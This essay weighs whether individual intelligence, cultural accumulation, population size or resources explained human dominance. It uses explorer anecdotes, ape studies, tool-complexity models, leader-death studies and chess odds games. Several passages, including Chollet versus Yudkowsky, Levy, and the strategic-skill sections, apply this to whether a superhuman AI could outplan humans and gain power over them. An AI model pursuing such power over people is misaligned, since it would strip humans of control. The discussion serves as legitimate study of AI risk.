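Researchers can compare people with apes, large societies with small ones, and groups with individuals, but they cannot rerun the rise of humans with less intelligent people or smaller tribes.

Much of this work concerns cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and practices that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures evolve, argue that it explains most of our species' success. In their view, people do well mainly by copying useful things from one another, keeping them, and occasionally improving them. They think individual cleverness helps but could not have produced that success alone.

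### Lost explorers and a Stone Age genius

Some of their best-known evidence comes from explorers who died in places where other people lived comfortably. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy retells two cases. In 1846, two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in sea ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic trip, but everyone died. The Netsilik Inuit regarded the same island as rich in resources. A little over 50 years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

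Surviving in the Arctic took a lot of learning. Inuit parkas held in heat but let moisture out. Snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, yet their walls stayed cold enough not to melt.

The second case is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861, local Aboriginal people gave its members cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers, who did not want to depend on people they thought inferior, then gathered and ground their own seeds without first roasting the seed cases. Their version satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths.

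These stories show that capable adults can fail to work out in months what a society has learned over generations. They don't show that numbers beat skill, since Britain had far more people than the Netsilik and could build steamships, yet Franklin's sailors couldn't build a snow house. Amundsen had access to the right knowledge and was willing to adopt it.

Grace makes a similar argument with two invented people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly other people's, including Alice's. He also benefits from better coordination. Alice's society might have managed an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob's has banks and instant messages.

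Grace concludes that human-level intelligence without a society achieves almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." The same reasoning applies to a machine somewhat cleverer than one person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

But the comparison between Alice and Bob changes culture enormously and intelligence only a little, so culture was bound to look more important. In the reverse comparison, a chimpanzee given Bob's house, kettle and internet connection still wouldn't order a drink. Modern comforts require both a human brain and a human culture, and we can't infer from either comparison how much an even better brain would add.

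### Toddlers and apes

In a more careful comparison, published in 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or following a pointing finger to find food.

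The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans are not much better than apes at reasoning in general, but are already much better at learning from others.

That fits the cultural account well, though the test was not quite even, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to read another species' signals. A ten-year-old would beat the chimpanzees at the physical tasks too, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement since age two comes from a maturing brain and how much from years of being taught.

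Children will even copy methods that don't work well. Levy describes an experiment in which an adult used a rake to pull in sweets with its prongs pointing down, so that many sweets slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and lost few sweets, while children tended to copy the adult. Levy argues that children do this because copying has generally served people better than working things out for themselves. A step that seems pointless may be necessary, as roasting nardoo is before eating it.

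### Do more people make better tools?

If humans rose mainly through culture, larger populations should have more of it. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) gives two reasons to expect this. A larger group contains more inventors, and it is less likely to lose a skill because more people know it.

Henrich turned this idea into a model in 2004 to explain why Tasmania seemed to have lost technology after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia. In the model, learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better, and a large population has more of these lucky few. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, give the version in which people also learn from their parents:

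change in average skill per generation = p × [−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)]

N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. α is the loss in a typical copy, β measures how much copies vary, and p is the share of learning that comes from the most skilled person instead of a parent. Skill grows when the part in square brackets is positive. If α is seven times β, it takes about 600 people to keep a skill from declining. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α ten times β, it takes about 12,000.

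In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the prediction on fishing tools in ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool in each group and the working parts in each tool. Ridley's *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* describes a stick for prying clams off a reef, which had one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which had 16.

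Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula (275,000 compared with 1,100) and between five and six times as many kinds of tool (71 compared with 13). Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Yap, which traded widely, had 43 kinds of tool, while remote Santa Cruz, whose population was almost as large, had 24.

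Ten island groups are a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found the same pattern in 40 societies around the world. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of tool they used to get food, and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The link seems to be weaker among hunter-gatherers. This is a problem for the cultural account, because people spread across most of the planet as hunter-gatherers, before anyone farmed.

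In a 2013 laboratory experiment described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size by dividing 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew a design in a computer game that scored how much food it would catch. After each of 15 rounds, the students saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most began with designs worse than the one in the video, but by the end, groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten it. Henrich, who had not taken part, summed up the lesson as "it's better to be social than smart." Groups of 16 did no better than groups of 8, however.

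Andersson and Read (2014) disputed the result in *Group size and cultural complexity*, where they reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014) answered in *Derex et al. reply* that they had challenged only one of several findings, namely that larger groups were better at keeping the more complex tool in use. Yong (2013) reported that a separate experiment led by Henrich also favoured larger groups.

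Having more people to learn from didn't help in an experiment with paper planes. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants could learn from the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw two or four had better planes to copy, but their own didn't fly further from one generation to the next. When each generation saw only one plane, the planes improved about as much as those of people who practised alone. One possible explanation is that several designs were too many to remember. A larger population may produce better ideas, but this doesn't help much if people can't take them in.

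### The challenge from archaeology

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the most thorough case against the importance of population size. They argued that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best hunter. If everyone learns only from a parent, p is zero in Henrich's equation and population size has no effect.

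They also doubted that Tasmania had declined. The only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which someone could make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy canoes, which are much harder to make.

Vaesen and colleagues then looked for studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and found eight. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported a link between population size and complexity. Four of the other six found that only environmental risk mattered. Even the two favourable results might reflect specialisation, since only a large society can support a full-time blacksmith.

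Henrich and colleagues replied that population size still matters if people learn even a little from those who are better than their parents, although skills then change more slowly. They pointed out that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. They also argued that critics should have counted all the people who share information, so a small band with many neighbours may belong to a large population.

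This last point is reasonable, and Yap fits it. But it makes the theory harder to test, because we don't know how often most past societies exchanged ideas. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, add that population matters much less in these models if complexity is instead defined by how the parts of a tool interact.

Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that put Europe's population at a historic low about 45,000 years ago, when a burst of new tools and art began there. That timing is also a problem for some researchers' view that a growing population caused the burst. Larger populations probably help, but the evidence that they drove the early human rise is weaker than the evidence that people depend on what they learn from others.

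### The case for better brains

In 2010 the psychologist Steven Pinker offered a rival account, in which humans rose mainly through individual reasoning. He argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", in which they use reasoning to overcome the defences of animals and plants. Those defences evolve over many generations, but a hunter can think of a new trap in an afternoon, too quickly for deer to evolve a way round it. Language and cooperation then make reasoning more valuable, because people can exchange good ideas.

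Of the explanations for the human rise, this one best supports the idea that humans won by out-planning their rivals. But deer, like gorillas, couldn't organise a response.

Culture also requires brains that can learn and improve on what they learn. Levy accepts this but thinks it often takes little intelligence. A person of ordinary intelligence can see that one bow shoots further than another.

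Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, measured both influences in one experiment. They gave 300 students 45 minutes to build a virtual totem pole. Players combined basic materials to make new items, then combined those to make tools such as axes, which let them cut logs for the pole. Some worked alone, while others could see what the rest of their group had made and how. Derex and Boyd also ran the game with simple bots that combined materials at random.

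| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 181 | 1,461 |
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |

Working in groups multiplied people's scores by eight but only doubled the bots'. The average group member outscored even the top score (1,250) among the 60 people who worked alone. This strongly supports the cultural account, at least within the game. But people working alone scored nearly twice as much as groups of bots, so being able to make sensible guesses helped more than having five companions who couldn't.

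That advantage is large partly because of the game. People already know that axes cut trees, and Derex and Boyd expect that reasoning would help less in a task such as building a kayak, where it is harder to see why each step matters. Random bots are also much worse at guessing than any ape.

Still, the scores suggest that it may be a mistake to ask whether skill or numbers mattered more, because each made the other more valuable. Groups also did much worse when players could see what others had made but not how. Their average score fell to 654, and no group beat the best person working alone.

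### Success without foresight

A society can also arrive at a good course of action without anyone having planned it. The economist Armen Alchian explained how in a 1950 article, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and someone who saw only those cars might think the drivers had planned well.

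Alchian argued that managers often can't know which price or product will earn the most, but firms that happen to choose well survive and others imitate them, perhaps without knowing why those firms succeeded. Levy notes that food taboos can work the same way, often serving a purpose that the people who follow them can't explain.

A simple calculation shows how much trial and selection can achieve. Suppose many people independently try something, and the quality of their tries follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread, with about two-thirds of tries falling within one standard deviation of the mean. The table gives the average quality of the best try.

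| Number of tries | Best try, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

A thousand mediocre planners can therefore produce one excellent plan, because one of them gets lucky. But each further improvement takes many more tries than the last. Raising the best try from three standard deviations above the mean to four takes about 40 times as many tries, and raising it from four to five takes over 100 times as many again.

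Skill reduces the number of tries needed. If a better planner's average try is one standard deviation above the crowd's, the best of ten tries by the planner is typically about as good as the best of 110 by the crowd, and the best of a thousand is about as good as the best of 50,000.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which they won't be if everyone learned from the same teacher and makes the same mistakes. It also assumes a bell curve, which may be wrong. If a few plans are vastly better than all the others, numbers help more than the table shows, and if quality has a ceiling, they help less. Finally, it assumes that the society survives its failures. A tribe can survive losing a hunter to a badly made trap, but a lost war may leave it no chance to try again.

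The most important assumption is that people can recognise the best try and keep it. Results depend partly on luck, so the try with the best result may not be the one of the highest quality. Suppose that quality accounts for a tenth of the variation in results and luck for the rest, with luck also following a bell curve. The try with the best result out of a million will then be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality, which is what people could get from ten tries if they judged quality perfectly.

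Keeping the best result matters just as much. Suppose ten people try something, the next ten start from the best result, and ten more start from the best of those. If improvement stays equally easy, the best result after 30 tries will be about 4.6 standard deviations above the original mean. Reaching that level without building on earlier results would take about 300,000 tries. Time helped humans in large part by letting them build on earlier results, which also helps explain why six people sharing their work could beat the best of 60 working alone.

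Institutions can help a society recognise and keep what works. A market drives out firms that lose money, even if nobody understands why they lost it. Levy argues that scientists are bad at finding faults in their own theories but good at finding them in other people's, so the scientific community judges ideas better than its members do. Where such institutions work well, a society can choose better strategies than any of its members would.

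### A better brain or a better civilization?

François Chollet, the creator of the AI programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that human intelligence resides mostly in civilization, such as in books, computers and science, and that a person's brain is one part of a much larger system. *The intelligence explosion revisited*, a 2019 paper on Bostrom's argument, makes a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology.

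Chollet pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and a clever human raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Similarly, an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a clever person does. Chollet argued that if brains alone gave people power, those with exceptionally high IQs would already run the world.

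MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His central objection was that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out what humans have achieved. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that doesn't mean no primate could reach the Moon. He argued that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds, so we can't infer from the limited success of human geniuses what a much better mind would do.

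This is a good answer to Chollet's point about IQ. It is less convincing as evidence that better brains bring large returns, because the gap between humans and chimpanzees includes everything humans have accumulated. People probably had brains about as good as ours two hundred thousand years ago, but they had no rockets. Yudkowsky also compares the civilizations of 2017 and 1517, when nobody shown the design of an air conditioner could have seen that it would cool a house. But people's brains were the same in both years, so that example supports Chollet.

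Two of Yudkowsky's examples better separate the effect of skill from the effect of numbers. In one, Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. The crowd had plenty of people to suggest moves, but it also had to recognise the best suggestion, and in chess that takes a strong player. Numbers are therefore a poor substitute for skill when judging a plan is about as hard as making it.

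The other is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general AI couldn't do the same with science or reasoning, and remarks that human civilization was self-taught too: "we didn't learn from aliens." AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture, at least in Go, but it still relied on numbers and time. Like AlphaZero, it played itself millions of times in a simulator and kept what worked.

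Levy reaches a milder conclusion than Chollet. Levy uses the term "Martian model" for the idea that people succeed by reasoning their way out of trouble, like the astronaut in *The Martian* who survives alone on Mars through science. Levy thinks this model is false, and that people fear superintelligence partly because they believe it. If intelligence didn't give humans their power, more of it may not give an AI power over humans.

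But Levy also accepts that an AI need not succeed in the way humans did, since people can outcompete birds without learning to fly. An AI might also acquire a culture of its own. Levy hopes it would then value human opinions for their diversity, because groups whose members disagree explore more possibilities. This hope seems fragile, because an AI could have a reason to keep some people around without having any reason to leave them in charge.

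Levy more usefully cites Richerson and Boyd's finding that copying works best when the environment changes, but not too quickly. If it never changed, genes could store the solutions. If it changes very fast, your parents' solutions won't work for you, and you do better to think of something new. Levy expects the internet to help people copy quickly enough to keep up. That may be true of new tools and techniques, but a struggle with a hostile AI would be new to everyone, so nobody would have experience for others to copy. Skill might then matter more than it did when humans spread across the planet.

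## Do abler leaders achieve much more than ordinary ones?

The effect of strategic skill is easier to isolate by comparing people who hold the same job than by comparing humans with other animals, which differ from us in many other ways. Two presidents of the same country have much the same army, laws and neighbours, so if the abler one achieves far more, the return to skill must be high. Most of the evidence concerns politicians and chief executives, whose work involves a good deal of strategy.

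### How able are the people in power?

Sweden has unusually good records of its leaders' abilities, because for decades its army tested nearly every young man at about 18. Each man took a written test of reasoning, verbal, spatial and technical ability and received a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for qualities such as perseverance and emotional stability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to the men's later careers.

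| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |

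Swedish leaders are cleverer than most people but not the cleverest in the country. The average man had a cognitive score of 5.1. Chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to 13 IQ points. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above it and earned a third as much as the chief executives.

Ability seems to help people rise. Average scores climb steadily from unsuccessful candidates to members of parliament. Elected politicians also score well above their brothers, so a privileged upbringing can't explain most of their lead over the population.

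Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs born leaders?* uses the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with more than $1.3 billion in assets outscored 83% of men on cognitive ability and 92% on the psychologist's rating, and was taller than 74%. The paper also combines the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. The psychologist's rating counted for almost twice as much as cognitive ability, and a centimetre of height counted for nearly as much as an IQ point. On this combined measure, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of men.

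But the top 5% contained more than 60,000 men. Many had become engineers or doctors, but about 18,000 had gone into management. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 of these men held less senior management jobs. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many didn't want the top job. They suggest that experience, connections and luck also matter, for example when someone lands a valuable internship early on.

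Among men who became chief executives, the three traits accounted for only 9% of the variation in pay, 7% of the variation in company size, and even less of the variation in how the men ran their companies. Companies whose bosses had higher cognitive scores were, if anything, slightly less profitable, perhaps because struggling companies look for cleverer bosses.

### When leaders die

These scores don't show how much difference leaders make, and neither does comparing economic growth under different leaders. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, so a strong economy may be the reason a leader stays in office, not the result of good leadership.

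Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They found 57 suitable cases between 1945 and 2000, and compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

A successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, and on average growth neither rose nor fell after the deaths. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual in either direction. The variance of the changes, a measure of their spread, was 31% greater than normal fluctuations in a country's growth would produce. When they repeated the test using dates five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual.

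The extra variance gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. If each leader's quality is unrelated to that of the one before, the formula is:

effect of one standard deviation of leader quality = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ, the standard deviation of annual growth, is about 6 percentage points. J, the variance of the changes divided by its ordinary value, is 1.312, and T is the five years on each side of the leader's death. The result is that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After a decade, the country's economy would be about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been.

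The effect depended on how much power the leader had. In autocracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual economic growth by 2.1 percentage points, while in democracies Jones and Olken found no detectable effect. Even among autocrats, the effect was strong only where there were no political parties. Leader quality therefore made a clear difference only when other people couldn't block the leader's decisions. An AI adviser that had to persuade a parliament might face the same limit.

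An effect of 1.5 points is large for a single person, but it would produce dominance only slowly. A leader two standard deviations above average would add about 3 points to annual growth. A country with a twentieth of its rival's output would need about a century of such leaders to catch up, if the two otherwise grew at the same rate.

### Skill, values and style

"Leader quality" in the calculation means anything about leaders that changes how fast the economy grows. That includes their goals and how they like to govern, as well as how well they pursue those goals, so this effect can't all be attributed to skill.

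China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. Mao forced farmers into collectives and launched the Cultural Revolution, while later leaders moved towards markets. But Mao also won a civil war and held power for more than 25 years, which suggests considerable strategic skill. The economy suffered largely because of what he was trying to do.

Mozambique is a similar case. Under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year. After Machel died in 1986, Joaquim Chissano introduced free-market policies and sought peace with the country's rebels, and growth averaged 2.4%. Chissano may have been a better strategist, but the change of policy could explain the recovery just as well.

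If skill and values vary independently among leaders, the effect of skill alone must be smaller than 1.5 points. It is hard to say how much smaller, because economic growth is a poor measure of success for leaders with other goals. For example, a dictator who ruins the economy but defeats every rival may be an excellent strategist.

### When the boss is in hospital

Companies usually have simpler goals than countries, so it should be easier to judge a chief executive by profits than to judge a national leader. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied what happened to 12,753 Danish firms when their chief executives went into hospital. It compared each firm with itself under the same chief executive, which avoids the problem that successful firms may attract better managers.

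A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profits from roughly 8.6% of the firm's assets to 8.1%, and also reduced investment. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect on profits was about half as large.

Business troubles might have made some chief executives ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that stress doesn't cause. Chief executives might also have hurried back to work when business was good, so the researchers predicted the length of each absence from how often that illness leads to a long hospital stay across Denmark. The effect remained in both cases.

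This is good evidence that chief executives matter, but it shows the effect of partly losing a boss, not the difference between an able boss and an ordinary one. Profits fell more when the absent chief executive was highly educated, which is a better clue to the value of skill. Even this is uncertain, since educated people may run different kinds of firm.

### Better management with the same managers

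The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues avoided some of these problems in an experiment published in 2013. They gave free advice from management consultants to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms. The consultants spent several months helping managers adopt routines such as recording defects and tracking stock. Other plants received only a short assessment.

Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that received the full advice, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues chose the plants at random, so the gains are unlikely to come from better firms seeking out advice.

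The experiment shows that better management can bring large gains, but it didn't make anyone a better strategist. The same managers ran the plants before and after. They gained knowledge that other people had already worked out, which is a resource, like the Inuit skills that Franklin's crews lacked. The Indian firms seem not to have adopted the routines earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would be profitable.

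### Why don't the cleverest people run everything?

Barak and Edelman take the Swedish scores as support for their view that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term planning. They expect AI's main advantage over people to be processing a lot of information quickly, an ability that intelligence tests roughly measure in humans. If this ability were the key to leading a company or country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean. Swedish leaders score less than one standard deviation above it.

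Grace gives more examples of clever people who don't end up in control. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also observes that intelligence often seems to bring the most success when people show it off. Comedians and songwriters sometimes become hugely successful through their wits. Engineers and scientists, who use their intelligence to make decisions about the world, less often become rich and famous.

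Some of these examples are weak. People don't join Mensa to seize power, and Grace admits that entertainment may be a field where a few winners take most of the rewards. But together the examples support Grace's main point that intelligence is one advantage among many. Money, allies and a good reputation can matter as much, and clever people don't automatically have them.

However, Barak and Edelman's standard is too demanding. Suppose that ability to lead follows a bell curve, and that only the ablest person in every thousand becomes a leader. Leaders' ability would then average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Their average test score would be above the mean by 3.4 standard deviations times the correlation between test scores and ability to lead, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

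| Correlation between test scores and ability to lead | Leaders' average test score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 |

Leaders would average three standard deviations above the mean only if almost nothing except test scores mattered. Even if intelligence were quite important, with a correlation of 0.5, the average leader would still fall well short of the top 0.1%.

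The Swedish chief executives' average of 0.85 fits a correlation of about 0.25 between test scores and leadership ability. If this is right, someone three standard deviations above the mean on the test would typically be only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in leadership ability. This supports a milder version of Barak and Edelman's conclusion, in which intelligence helps leaders but other qualities matter more.

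### Ability that nobody uses

The calculation assumes that the best leaders get the job. In practice, a party may promote its most loyal members, and a board may choose whoever is most charming at an interview. In the study by Adams and colleagues, for example, founders and heirs who ran their family's company scored about half a standard deviation lower on cognitive ability than chief executives of non-family companies. If abler candidates are often passed over, the scores of existing leaders are weak evidence of what a cleverer leader could achieve.

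Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. This is reasonable, but companies sometimes miss profitable improvements. The Indian firms had gone without cheap routines that raised productivity by 17%, and a candidate's poor judgement is harder to notice than an untidy warehouse.

Even a leader's record may reveal little about their ability. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) found that only a few national leaders made a statistically significant contribution to growth, and concluded that it is hard to know who is good for growth. Jones and Olken's figures help explain why. If a leader's quality typically shifts growth by 1.5 percentage points and luck shifts it by 6 in any one year, luck would account for about three-quarters of the variation in leaders' five-year averages. A country could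 easily dismiss a good leader after a few unlucky years, or keep a poor one after a few lucky ones.

Test scores are also a poor measure of strategic skill. In the Swedish test, 18-year-olds solved problems on paper. They didn't have to predict what a rival would do, or change a plan when the rival did something else. Founders often do impressively well in business despite their lower scores, which suggests that the test fails to measure something important.

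Barak and Edelman doubt that leadership talent is as easy to measure, or to transfer between jobs, as chess talent. Their example is Steve Jobs, who was far more successful at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded after leaving Apple. But if nobody can measure leadership talent well, low scores on another test can't show that it has little value. Edelman later agreed with a critic that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, and added that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find.

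### Are people too alike?

Yudkowsky's objection to Chollet applies to these studies too. If people differ very little compared with the range of possible minds, even the best leaders may be only slightly better strategists than the rest. Luck and connections would then decide most careers, and the studies would show little about what a much larger advantage in skill could do. Similarly, a race between cars with nearly equal engines depends mostly on the drivers, so it shows little about how much a far more powerful engine would help.

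Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, the best human players are about 2,000 Elo points above the worst, and rough estimates put amateurs 400 to 2,800 points above random play. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

This is a good reason to think people can differ a great deal in skill. It doesn't show how much they differ in strategic skill outside games, or how much better an AI could be than the best human.

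Adams and colleagues divided the Swedish men with the highest cognitive scores into groups of about 1% of the population each, and found that chief executives' pay kept rising at roughly the same rate up to the top group. This is evidence against the idea that returns to intelligence have already run out at the top of the human range, although pay is only a rough measure of what an executive achieves.

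The rise was modest, though, and these studies found no advantage as large as a grandmaster's over an amateur. This may be because leaders differ less in strategic skill than chess players do in chess skill, or because the same difference in skill improves a leader's results less. Only the second would be an obstacle for an AI that was a far better strategist than any human leader.

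## How large a disadvantage in resources can skill overcome?

Chess has an accepted measure of skill, and games in which the stronger player starts with a handicap test how large a shortage of resources skill can overcome. The careers of leaders can't show this, because leaders rarely get to repeat their work with half the money or a quarter of the troops.

### Putting a number on skill

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the ratings that chess players use. For two players, A and B, the formula is:

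expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 0.5 per game. A 100-point rating lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76, and a 400-point lead to 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the higher-rated player's expected score to the opponent's by ten.

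When a handicap makes a match even, the missing piece is worth the difference between the players' ratings. If a 2000-rated player without a knight scores 50% against a 1500-rated player, the knight is worth 500 points in that match.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In the chess post, titotal tried to find which handicap would let an ordinary player beat Stockfish 14. With a rating of about 1100, titotal was nearly 2,450 points below Stockfish. The Elo formula gives a player that far behind about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning with equal pieces.

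When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish lost two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal won only after about 30 more, a win rate of about 2%. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

titotal's method was to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so a full army is worth 39. Against a side with no queen, titotal had 39 points to 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the score was 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for setting traps.

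An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but it helped titotal far less against Stockfish. A rook starts in the corner and is usually most useful late in the game. In effect, titotal played the opening with equal pieces, and by the time the rook was in play, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. A resource that takes a long time to bring into use may therefore come too late to help.

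titotal saw the queen games as an answer to Robert Miles, who thinks an amateur simply can't expect to beat a grandmaster. An amateur can, given an extra queen.

### Engines that specialise in odds

Stockfish was an easy opponent for this experiment because its programmers designed it to play with a full set of pieces. Volunteers have now trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, to play with pieces missing.

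Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares results at knight odds, in games of 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds a move. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won three, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters, a score of 33%. The specialised Leela did much better, winning 14, drawing two and losing two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, a score of 83%. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different.

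Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a more demanding test, held in November 2025. LeelaRookOdds started 31 games a rook down against players with an average rating of 2166. The strongest was an International Master (the title below grandmaster) rated 2463. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew eight and lost five.

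Leela scored 71% even without a rook. Under the Elo formula, that is the expected score for a player rated about 155 points above their opponents, so Leela performed like a human rated 2321. Most of its opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and their ratings may have lagged behind their ability, in which case Leela performed above 2321.

Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something, and they usually lost through a series of small errors rather than one obvious mistake. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, rates how closely a player's moves match an engine's choices. Nobody who beat Leela scored below 97% on this measure, and some players who scored 92% lost.

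### What thinking time is worth

Leela does even better when its opponents have less time. In blitz games at rook odds, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Their average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of about 2909.

This is almost 600 points higher than Leela's performance in Jerusalem. Since Leela played quickly in both cases, most of the difference probably comes from the humans' thinking time. In a 60-move game, the Jerusalem players had two hours each and the blitz players had five minutes. If 24 times as much time is worth 600 points, each doubling is worth about 130. The true figure may be lower if the young players in Jerusalem were underrated.

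Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds engines on computers at home, makes a similar estimate. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), he suggested that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus one second a move plays about as well as a 2200-rated player with half an hour plus ten seconds a move. In these games, extra time can make up for a gap of several hundred rating points.

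In 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to the chess engine Leela by 14 to 2 when it started without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

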